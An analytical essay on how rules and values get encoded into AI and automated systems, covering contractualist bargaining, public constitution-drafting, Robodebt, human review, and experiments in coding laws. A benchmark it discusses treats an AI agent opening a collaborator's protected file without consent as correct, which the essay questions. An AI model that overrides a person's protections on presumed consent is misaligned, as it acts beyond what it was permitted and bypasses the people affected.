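Levine and colleagues treat a contract as an agreement that leaves each party better off than it would be without one, and that nobody obtained by deception, manipulation or coercion. Many arrangements might qualify. To choose among them, they suggest a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, which picks the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of gains:

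$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x).$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much better off person $i$ is under $x$ than with no agreement.

Suppose the congregation and the shopkeepers of Well Street quarrel on every holy day, with people standing in the road and drivers sounding their horns. Any of three arrangements would leave both groups better off.

| Closure | Congregation's gain | Shopkeepers' gain | Sum | Product |
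|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset to nightfall | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| During services only | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| One hour | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Full closure gives the largest total gain, but closing the street only during services gives the largest product of gains, which is Nash's criterion, because multiplying gives more weight to whoever gains least. An arrangement that makes anyone worse off does not count as a contract, so each party has a veto.

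The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If the council pays the shopkeepers compensation worth 3 to them for as long as the dispute lasts, their gain from each possible deal falls by 3. The full closure now leaves them worse off than no deal. Closing during services scores $5\times1=5$ and closing for one hour scores $2\times4=8$, so the one-hour closure wins. The result changes because the shopkeepers now lose less if the talks fail, even though nobody's view of the holy day has changed. A contractualist therefore needs a fair starting point as well as a fair negotiation, and the formula does not provide that starting point.

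### Cheaper ways to the same agreement

An autonomous minibus cannot consult everyone affected by each decision it makes. Levine and colleagues propose that a system approximate the ideal agreement by simpler methods, as they think people do, and put in more effort only when it is worth it. They call this *resource-rational contractualism*.

Negotiation among the affected people takes the most effort. A system can instead simulate the negotiation using a model of what each party wants, which is called *virtual bargaining*. *Universalisation* takes less effort still, because the system only has to predict what would happen if everyone acted the same way. One hurried driver in Well Street hardly disturbs the walkers, but if every hurried driver used it, the closure would have no effect. Following a *cached* rule, the stored result of earlier bargaining, such as "stay out until nightfall", takes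 the least effort. A community can also cache the weight that each person's welfare should get and let the system work out the best action from those weights.

The system picks the method $m$ with the largest expected benefit after costs:

$$\max_m\;E\!\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method arrives at and $C$ covers computing, storage and the trouble of asking people. On an ordinary holy day, the cached rule might give a benefit of 20 at a cost of 1, and simulated bargaining a benefit of 21 at a cost of 5. The rule wins by 19 to 16. If a burst water main has flooded every other road, the rule might give only 4 and bargaining 18, so bargaining wins by 13 to 3.

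A technical weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units used to measure people's gains. Nash's choice doesn't, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. Subtracting a cost removes this property. Doubling the numbers for ten people multiplies the benefit by 1,024 but leaves the cost the same, so the system would bargain far more often even though only the units had changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible version, and a workable one would need an agreed scale.

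Their best illustration is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. All the affected neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and agree to the late hours. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. A system that had this information, and treated the ban as a rough substitute for the neighbours' agreement, could justify an exception. The same reasoning helps with open texture. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" might be read as allowing an ordinary car bringing a doctor and excluding an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend.

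Levine and colleagues also tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the collaborator cannot be reached. Breaking the rule brought a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone in the 120 easy stories, while in the 120 hard ones it did minor harm but left everyone better off. Models told to apply the obvious rule used little computation and did badly on the hard stories. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both sets but used the most computation. Models told to first choose a method fell in between.

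This shows that a prompt can make models spend effort selectively. It is weak evidence that the models found what people would agree to, because the researchers set the correct answers themselves. They defined correctness as mutual benefit, which the bargaining prompt also told the models to maximise, and in every hard story the correct answer was to break the rule.

### Why people want what they want

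Bargaining needs some record of what each party cares about. Economists usually record this as a ranking of outcomes, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking leaves out too much. Two residents may both prefer Well Street closed, one to keep the holy day free of work and the other for the quiet. A system that stored only their rankings could not predict that they would disagree about allowing a silent minibus.

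Rankings also mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including addiction and social pressure. Someone who scrolls through a feed all evening because of addiction looks the same in a ranking as someone who thinks the evening well spent. And when people disagree, rankings show that one group puts free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, but not the reasons either group could give the other.

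When values are written as text, a model can read one principle in two ways, as in the birthday picnic example. Edelman and colleagues blame this on a lack of structure. For example, if a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty.

Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which put some structure on what counts as a value or a norm without fixing which ones people should hold. They describe four ways to do this. A designer can admit only values that people hold for their own sake, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. A designer can also require a norm to be based on a practice that a community really accepts. A third way is to check whether a norm serves the purpose of norms, such as letting people with different interests live together. The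 fourth is to require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which three of them had developed earlier. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that case would become wiser, and the values that do best in these comparisons are chosen. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had lost.

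That figure is impressive for such a subject, but it is easier to agree that a procedure is fair than to live under its results. The interviews may also change what people are saying. Participants who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up considering whether the girl could consult mentors and connect the choice to her faith. Some believers would say that the command itself was the value and that the interview turned it into something else. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

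### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Some developers have asked the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled in a pilot.

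Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They started from 21 example statements, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To select from these, the researchers sorted the voters into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree, the score is $0.95\times0.60=0.57$, even though about 83% of all voters are in favour. The researchers kept the top 95 ideas only because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. This put the cut-off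 at 0.723, a score that two groups reach when about 85% of each agrees.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more stress on objectivity and access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each and kept everything else the same, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions.

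The publicly guided model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly guided model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. But the publicly guided model declined political questions more often, so its answers matched American opinion slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points in every political group. The public had evidently asked for an impartial model, not necessarily one that shared their views.

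None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each one. Some principles would also be hard to check. Edelman and colleagues say that no system could apply "The AI should be fun" consistently.

A later exercise gave the public less control. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers, and the company compared their rankings with those a model derived from its Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political, sexual and conspiracy-related content. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or deferred others, and it did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI consulted the participants, but a contractualist would want them to make the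 final decision.

### Three residents and a driverless bus

A group that has the final say on a rule can still reach contradictory conclusions by voting. Suppose the custom closes Well Street to the minibus only if it covers this part of the street and a driverless bus counts as traffic. Three residents give their honest opinions.

| | Custom covers the street | Driverless bus counts as traffic | Closed to the bus |
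|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the same pattern among three judges deciding whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and traces the modern discussion to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) recounts List and Pettit's 2002 proof that no voting procedure meeting a few natural conditions can always avoid this inconsistency. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent opinions and treat all voters alike and all propositions alike.

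Both ways of voting have a drawback. If the town votes on the premises and the computer derives the conclusion, the minibus is kept out, although two in three residents think it may enter. If the town votes only on the conclusion, the minibus may enter, but the town has no agreed reason for admitting it, and so no guidance for deciding about a driverless taxi or the next street.

Voting on premises suits programmers, because they can put a rule and the definitions of its terms on separate lines. It also encourages tactical voting. Ben thinks the custom covers the street but wants the bus let through. If he falsely votes "no" on the custom, that premise fails by two votes to one and the bus gets through. The software would then record that Well Street has no closure, and it would admit lorries as well.

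Participants in Huang and colleagues' study also voted on each statement separately. Two principles can each win wide support and still conflict in a particular conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

### One rule or several

Voters may also disagree about what they want. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build systems that accommodate people with different values, for instance by giving each community its own rules.

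Suppose 100 residents vote on whether streets should close on holy days. Thirty-five of the 40 who live on Well Street want closures, as do 5 of the 60 who live elsewhere. If the town sets a single rule by majority vote, every street stays open and 40 people are outvoted. If each area decides for itself, Well Street closes, the other streets stay open, and only 10 people are outvoted.

Separate rules do this well only if each rule mostly affects the people who voted for it. A driver who crosses town every day must obey Well Street's closure but has no vote there. The five Well Street residents who wanted it open agreed with most of the town, but they are a small minority on their own street. If ten streets close at different times, an ambulance may have no way through. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts that some high-stakes cases require everyone to converge on one answer.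 Obvious examples are which side of the road to drive on and whether to brake for a pedestrian.

Some proposals compromise between one rule and many. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models every two years, after three months of training. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one document but marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, to keep lasting disagreement on the record. The ban on vehicles in Well Street might be marked as settled and its application to a driverless minibus as contested, though the minibus would still need an instruction.

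### Outvoted minorities

A constitution drafted by the public governs the model even for users who voted against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's exercise, which it describes as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus is meant to prevent the worst results of majority rule by scoring a statement zero if one whole group rejects it.

But the protection covers only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to find. It found two groups among a thousand people. If a congregation made up 3% of one of those groups and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.97. Organisers could make every congregation its own group, but someone would have to decide who counts as a group, and because the score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, it shrinks as groups are added. With five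 groups at 90% agreement each, the score is about 0.59, which is below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used.

A contractualist can reply that voting was always a substitute for agreement, and that bargaining treats minorities better. The congregation may care a lot about eight holy days a year and very little about parking, so it can concede on parking in exchange for what it wants on the holy days. A vote that counts each person equally on each question doesn't allow this trade. This is a good reason to let communities negotiate packages of rules, though a small group with little to offer will still do poorly.

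### Consent that nobody gave

If a machine damages a man's fence on the grounds that he would have agreed to it, he can fairly object that he never did. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to John Rawls's theory of justice in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and so cannot bind anyone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, likewise thinks that people's active endorsement makes principles binding in a way that justification alone does not.

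The noise ordinance example does not resolve this, because the neighbours in it really consent, while the research collaborator whose file the agent opens does not.

Defenders can say that hypothetical agreement is a test of fairness, not actual consent. If everybody affected would accept a rule on fair terms, that is a reason to think it treats them fairly, and people have reason to follow fair rules whether or not they agreed to them. This seems right for choosing among rules when nobody can be asked. It is a weaker justification for overriding a rule that protects a particular person when that person may be available to ask in an hour.

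The test also works only if the simulation is accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared surveys of real people with the answers of six language models playing 640 invented citizens. The answers differed from the population's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, no model got the direction of the difference right more than 51 times. A system with errors this large should not be relied on to determine what the neighbours would have agreed to.

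Levine and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which AI debaters represent the different parties and a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain they reach. The system could then reuse approved bargains as cached rules. This safeguard would restore some real consent, provided the people affected sit on the committee.

### Rules that are not for sale

Many of the people who observe the closure of Well Street consider it a duty to God that they are not entitled to waive. Offering them a new community hall in exchange would be an insult. In their bargaining prompt, Levine and colleagues instruct the model to ignore all prior assumptions about rights and virtue, which rules out this position before bargaining begins. They acknowledge that their approximations might suit religious doctrines differently, but none of their hard stories includes a person who would refuse every offer.

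The theory accommodates such people better than the prompt does. If every arrangement that admits vehicles leaves the congregation worse off by its own standards, none of those arrangements is a contract, and the parties can bargain only about other things, such as the route of the diversion. Edelman and colleagues' approach would help here, because a record of why the congregation refuses would distinguish a sacred duty from a demand for very high compensation.

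Anyone can claim to have a sacred duty. If refusing to bargain wins a veto, shopkeepers may claim such a duty to protect their Saturday trading. A system could give more weight to commitments that people have kept even when doing so was hard, such as a congregation's practice, over generations, of walking to prayers in the rain. But two sincere refusals can still be incompatible. If the congregation cannot accept any vehicle in the street and a dialysis patient who lives there needs one, no arrangement leaves both better off, and the method produces no agreed rule for the minibus to follow.

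## Leaving some rules uncoded and the decision with people

A human bus driver who reached Well Street during a dispute over the closure would probably stop and ask somebody. An elder on the pavement might wave the bus through because it was taking a dialysis patient home, without anyone having to decide then what the rule meant for the next bus. Some legal scholars and philosophers think that much of law and custom depends on case-by-case judgments like this, and that some norms stop being norms when a machine applies them.

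Their arguments rest on three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Better decisions:** people who use their judgement reach better results than a program does.
- **Reasons and a hearing:** whoever decides against a person owes that person an explanation and a chance to reply, even if the decision is correct.
- **Room to disobey:** someone who cannot break a rule is not respecting it.

Error rates could settle the claim about better decisions, but they are barely relevant to what officials owe people and irrelevant to whether forced obedience is a kind of respect.

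### Text that people can argue about

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes law that works through text from law that works through code. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), which sets out her view to answer it, explains that the open texture of legal language lets each side argue for its own reading. Code does not allow this, because the programmer chose a reading before the case arose. The effect, in Hildebrandt's words, is to "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

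When a person drives on a closed road, a council has written the rule, a police officer decides whether to apply it, and a magistrate decides what "vehicle" means in it. They act at different times and can correct each other. For the minibus, an engineer may have made all three decisions in one line of code.

Hildebrandt accepts a role for computers in law. Her *Legal Protection by Design* (2011) proposes that any technology that regulates people should be compatible with democratically made law, and that people should be able to resist the technology and contest it in court. This requires more than building legal compliance into a product, because a compliant product may still give its users no way to object.

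*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* replies that code is open to dispute too, because people can ask whether the programmers considered all the relevant facts and rules and formalised them correctly. The paper accepts that such systems will always make mistakes, and proposes building in ways for people to appeal a program's decision and for courts to overrule it. This is a fair answer to the idea that code is closed by nature, but it helps only people who know that a program decided their case and can get its rules.

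### What officials owe the person

American law generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away a benefit. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was weakening both protections. People can't learn much from a notice if the system keeps no record of the rules it applied, and a hearing does little to protect them if the hearing officer assumes the computer is right.

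Citron also argued that programmers were making law without anyone's permission. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. To change so many rules openly, an agency would normally have had to publish them and invite comments.

Her remedies include recording the facts and rules behind each decision and requiring hearing officers to explain how much they relied on the computer. She would automate precise rules and leave decisions that call for discretion to people. For example, a program could check whether an applicant is over 65, but an official would judge whether the applicant had "good cause" for missing an appointment.

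### When nobody can break the rule

Roger Brownsword, a legal theorist, uses the term *technological management* for replacing a rule about what people ought to do with a design that fixes what they can do. It is close to what computer scientists call regimentation. In his example from *Technological Management and the Rule of Law* (2016), a golf club can tell members where not to drive their carts, or it can provide carts that stop when they go out of bounds. With the second option, golfers no longer decide whether to obey. Brownsword worries that people who live among such designs may lose the habit of doing the right thing because it is right.

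Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, is more concerned with power. He studies "algorithmic intermediaries", the computer systems through which people now deal with each other, such as search engines and online marketplaces. Their operators can watch these dealings and intervene as they happen, so they can prevent an act that a legislature could only threaten to punish. Lazar points out that this fuller enforcement leaves little room to resist. In 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, which she could not have done if a gate had admitted only white passengers to the seats.

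Even so, Lazar does not want to abolish this sort of power. He thinks people can exercise it properly if their aims are justified, their procedures are legitimate, and they have the authority to use it.

The argument concerns free choice for the people a machine governs, so the minibus itself doesn't need any. But the minibus replaces a driver who could choose. A council that wanted to keep an unpopular minority off the buses would once have needed its drivers to cooperate, and some might have refused. A law-following agent would restore part of that check by refusing illegal orders, but it would still carry out a cruel order that was legal.

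Room to disobey is also much less valuable for some rules than for others. Few people resent a lift that will not move while its doors are open. The case for leaving room is strongest when the rule may well be wrong and breaking it does little harm. Those conditions fit the Well Street closure much better than the rule against hitting pedestrians.

### How Robodebt worked

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which people came to call Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Under Australian law, the amount of a benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. The tax office had figures from employers, but these covered much longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system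 worked like this:

1. It divided the tax office's figure equally among the fortnights under review.
2. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income by a deadline.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little, it assumed that she had earned the average in every fortnight.
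5. It recalculated the benefit on that assumption and demanded the difference.

Suppose a benefit, with invented rates, pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Mia works in a warehouse for the first half of the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her employer's return shows $26,000 for the year.

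The average is $26{,}000/26=1{,}000$ dollars a fortnight. On that income, the benefit would be

$$500-0.5\times(1{,}000-100)=50.$$

The system calculates that Mia received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $6,435. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips or bank statements that may be five years old.

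The court declared debts like this invalid because the law made the benefit depend on fortnightly income, and the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. The calculation would have been just as unlawful if an official had done it on paper.

### Who knew, and what it cost

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It later promised to refund all the money it had collected, and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026, after new evidence emerged, the court approved a second settlement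 of up to A$548.5 million. Some of that money is for people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

Much of the new evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". As the court recounts, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a memo of February 2015, the responsible minister was told that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached the Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and included the false statement that the method of calculating payments would stay the same.

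People outside the department had several chances to stop the scheme. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears welfare appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government neither appealed nor changed the system. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against it five times in a year and then learned that his appointment would end. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them.

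Officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and in April 2017 he concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

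### The code, the policy or the missing people

The software did have faults. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, reposted by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's account of incomes counted twice because the system had misidentified employers. But software without bugs would still have sent Mia her false debt, because the policy required averaging. The main failure was that the policy set the wrong rule, and the software made things worse by following it.

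A faithful translation of the statute would probably have stopped the scheme, because a program that calculates a fortnightly benefit needs a fortnightly income and would have reported that the figure was missing. By default, the policy instead treated the average as true unless the recipient proved otherwise. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence against the "rules as code" movement, and much stronger evidence that whoever chooses the default for missing facts can in effect change the law without amending it.

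Removing people from the decision also mattered. According to the Royal Commission's report, as Self Employed Australia reproduces it, compliance officers had previously examined files, talked to recipients and sought information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. They had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the tax figure became the main evidence, the recipient had to disprove it, and the department aimed to do nearly everything online. According to the whistleblower, staff could not check the results against evidence people had already sent in. A pilot had implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

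One phone call to Mia's employer would have exposed the mistake. But the department could achieve the savings it had promised only by leaving out the people who would have made such calls and noticed that the policy was wrong. It had been reviewing about 20,000 files for each year of tax data, and the scheme started with 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to review at 20,000 a year.

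This only partly supports the claim that people make better decisions. But an officer told to apply averaging by hand would have produced the same debts more slowly, and the lawyers, ministers and investigators above the program were all human.

Robodebt more strongly supports the case for giving people reasons and a hearing. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether they were wrong. The scheme also shows why room to disobey matters. Someone who disputes a bill can usually refuse to pay it, which leaves the creditor to prove the debt in court. Robodebt's recipients often lost that option because the department could take the money before proving the debt.

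### A Dutch scandal with people in it

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and often reclaimed a whole year's benefits over a small paperwork error. A parliamentary committee called its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month.

Here, officials did review the files, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that a learned model chose which applications they checked, that it used nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials weren't told why it had picked a particular family. Officials reclaimed everything because of a harsh human reading of the statute, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Parents could have a hearing and still lose, because the judges applied the same reading. Adding a person to a process does little good if that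 person applies the same bad rule and has no independent information.

### Like cases and unlike cases

Defenders of coded rules can point out that when people have discretion, the outcome often seems to depend on who happens to decide. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Some difference between judges is expected, but the merits of their cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

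A coded rule always gives the same answer to the same inputs. An auditor can test it for prejudice by changing an applicant's nationality and running it again, which nobody can do with a judge. Treating like cases alike is a large part of what people mean by the rule of law, so this is a serious argument against leaving decisions to discretion.

But which cases count as alike depends on what the program records. Robodebt would have treated Mia like a claimant who earned $1,000 every fortnight because their annual totals matched, though annual totals were the wrong thing to compare. One mistaken rule can affect 433,000 people, while an inconsistent judge harms only some of those who appear before her. Coding a rule therefore seems safest when few facts are relevant and the system has them.

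### Referral, reasons, appeal and override

Most practical proposals combine programs with people. Under *referral*, the program decides clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. Somebody must then code another rule for what counts as doubtful and decide what happens during the wait. While it waits, the minibus can stop before the corner of Well Street, provided it does not block an ambulance. Robodebt's default was to collect the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency generally not start or continue recovering a debt while somebody is disputing it.

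European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. An organisation might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

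A high rate of agreement with a program does not show that reviewers are checking for mistakes. If the program is right 95 times in 100, an employee who approves everything unread will also be right 95 times. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them.

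Human review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family and could depart from the score. By contrast, Robodebt's staff could not check old evidence, and the Dutch officials did not know why they were looking at a file. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a reviewer needs separate information and the power to act on it.

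*Mandatory reasons* make the other safeguards usable, because people can hardly contest a debt without knowing how the department calculated it. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts, and that a body audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditor.

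An appeal can correct one person's case and leave the program unchanged, as the tribunal's 29 decisions did. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that agencies alert senior officials to important rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. A stronger design would automatically suspend a rule for everyone once a tribunal had rejected it. This would have limited Robodebt's damage, but a single mistaken ruling could also halt a lawful programme. Carney, the former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the procedural reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

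An *override* lets a person set aside the program's answer in a particular case, as when an elder admits the dialysis patient's bus. It also brings back the inconsistency of human judgment. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a recommendation based on the defendant's risk score. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. Requiring a written reason for each override at least lets an auditor look for patterns like this and gives the defendant something to appeal.

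## Does the written rule say what to do? Coding experiments and driverless cars

A program applies its rule the same way to everyone, which judges often fail to do. But if two programmers would have coded the rule differently, the outcome depends on which of them wrote the program, and that inconsistency is harder to notice than inconsistency in a courtroom.

How much this matters depends on where a rule gets its meaning, and three of the approaches described so far differ on that. Formal translation works only if someone can fix the meaning before the machine has to apply the rule. Legal alignment can leave the wording open, but competent readers then have to reach much the same conclusion about a new case, and language models sometimes fail to do so even with a single sentence. The third approach, having machines learn from conduct, takes a rule's meaning from what people do in practice.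 On this view, if the posted limit is 55 miles per hour and nobody objects to 60, the norm on that road is 60.

Researchers can test how fully a written rule specifies what to do by having several people code it independently and comparing their programs.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit seems like one of the easiest rules to code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues used one in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment they presented in 2013. According to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, 52 programmers independently wrote programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica reported in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks, and they all used the same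 data: a table of speed limits and records from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour.

One group was told to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, which meant tolerating minor infractions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers also went through the specification with that group in person.

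*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive and the "intent" group issued one. The "letter" group averaged a ticket every eight seconds, for a driver who rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Across all the programs, the count ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

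The students disagreed even though they had exact speeds and limits. Suppose the limit is 55 and the sensor records 57, 56, 55, 54, 56, 58 and 55.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 4 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for the whole trip | 1 |
| None within 5 miles per hour of the limit | 0 |

The first three programs flag the same readings as too fast and differ only in what they count as one offence. Lawmakers hardly needed to define that when an officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote one ticket. With a continuous sensor, leaving it undefined has absurd effects, because a program that counts readings would issue about twice as many tickets for the same driving if the sensor took readings twice as often.

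This is a smaller problem for formal translation than it appears from the headline figures. A driverless car that only has to choose its own speed can use the hard constraint $v\le 55$, which involves no counting. The method of counting matters again if the car's planner weighs penalties. At 50 units per breach, a trip with 498 readings above the limit would carry a penalty of 24,900 units if the planner counted readings and 50 if it counted trips. Cars using these two methods would drive very differently under the same speed limit.

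The researchers also caused much of the gap between 498 and 1 by giving the two groups different instructions. Agreement within each group would be better evidence about the rule itself, but a single figure per group can't show how closely its members agreed. It also isn't obvious that the letter of the law requires a count of 498. The students had no legal training, and I would be surprised if many traffic courts treated one drive as 498 offences. The safest conclusion is that small choices programmers make when filling gaps in a rule can have very large effects.

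The researchers drew a similar lesson. They recommended that a legislature or police authority have a specification drafted and rigorously tested, and warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors. Defenders of formal translation can accept this advice, since it implies that somebody can fix the meaning in advance. But the specification then settles questions the statute left open, so whoever writes it is partly making the law. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the conference session, pointed out that this already happens in tax software. TurboTax contains many judgements about tax law, and the Internal Revenue Service accepts them more or less without question.

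Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Nearly all said no, and one said yes if she could write in an exception for herself. The students may have just disliked the idea of being caught. But their answers also fit the view that practice decides what a rule requires, because they had coded a rule much stricter than the one they expected to live under.

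### Three coders and a copyright act

The students' lack of legal training is an obvious explanation for the spread. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, a language built on defeasible deontic logic.

In the first week, each coder worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on the copyright exceptions for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. At the start of the second week, the three met for two hours and agreed on definitions for the main terms. They then coded three other sections of the Act, again alone. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of terms the two coders shared by the average number they had written, and did the same for rules. The table gives the averages over the three pairs.

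| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.9% | 38.7% |

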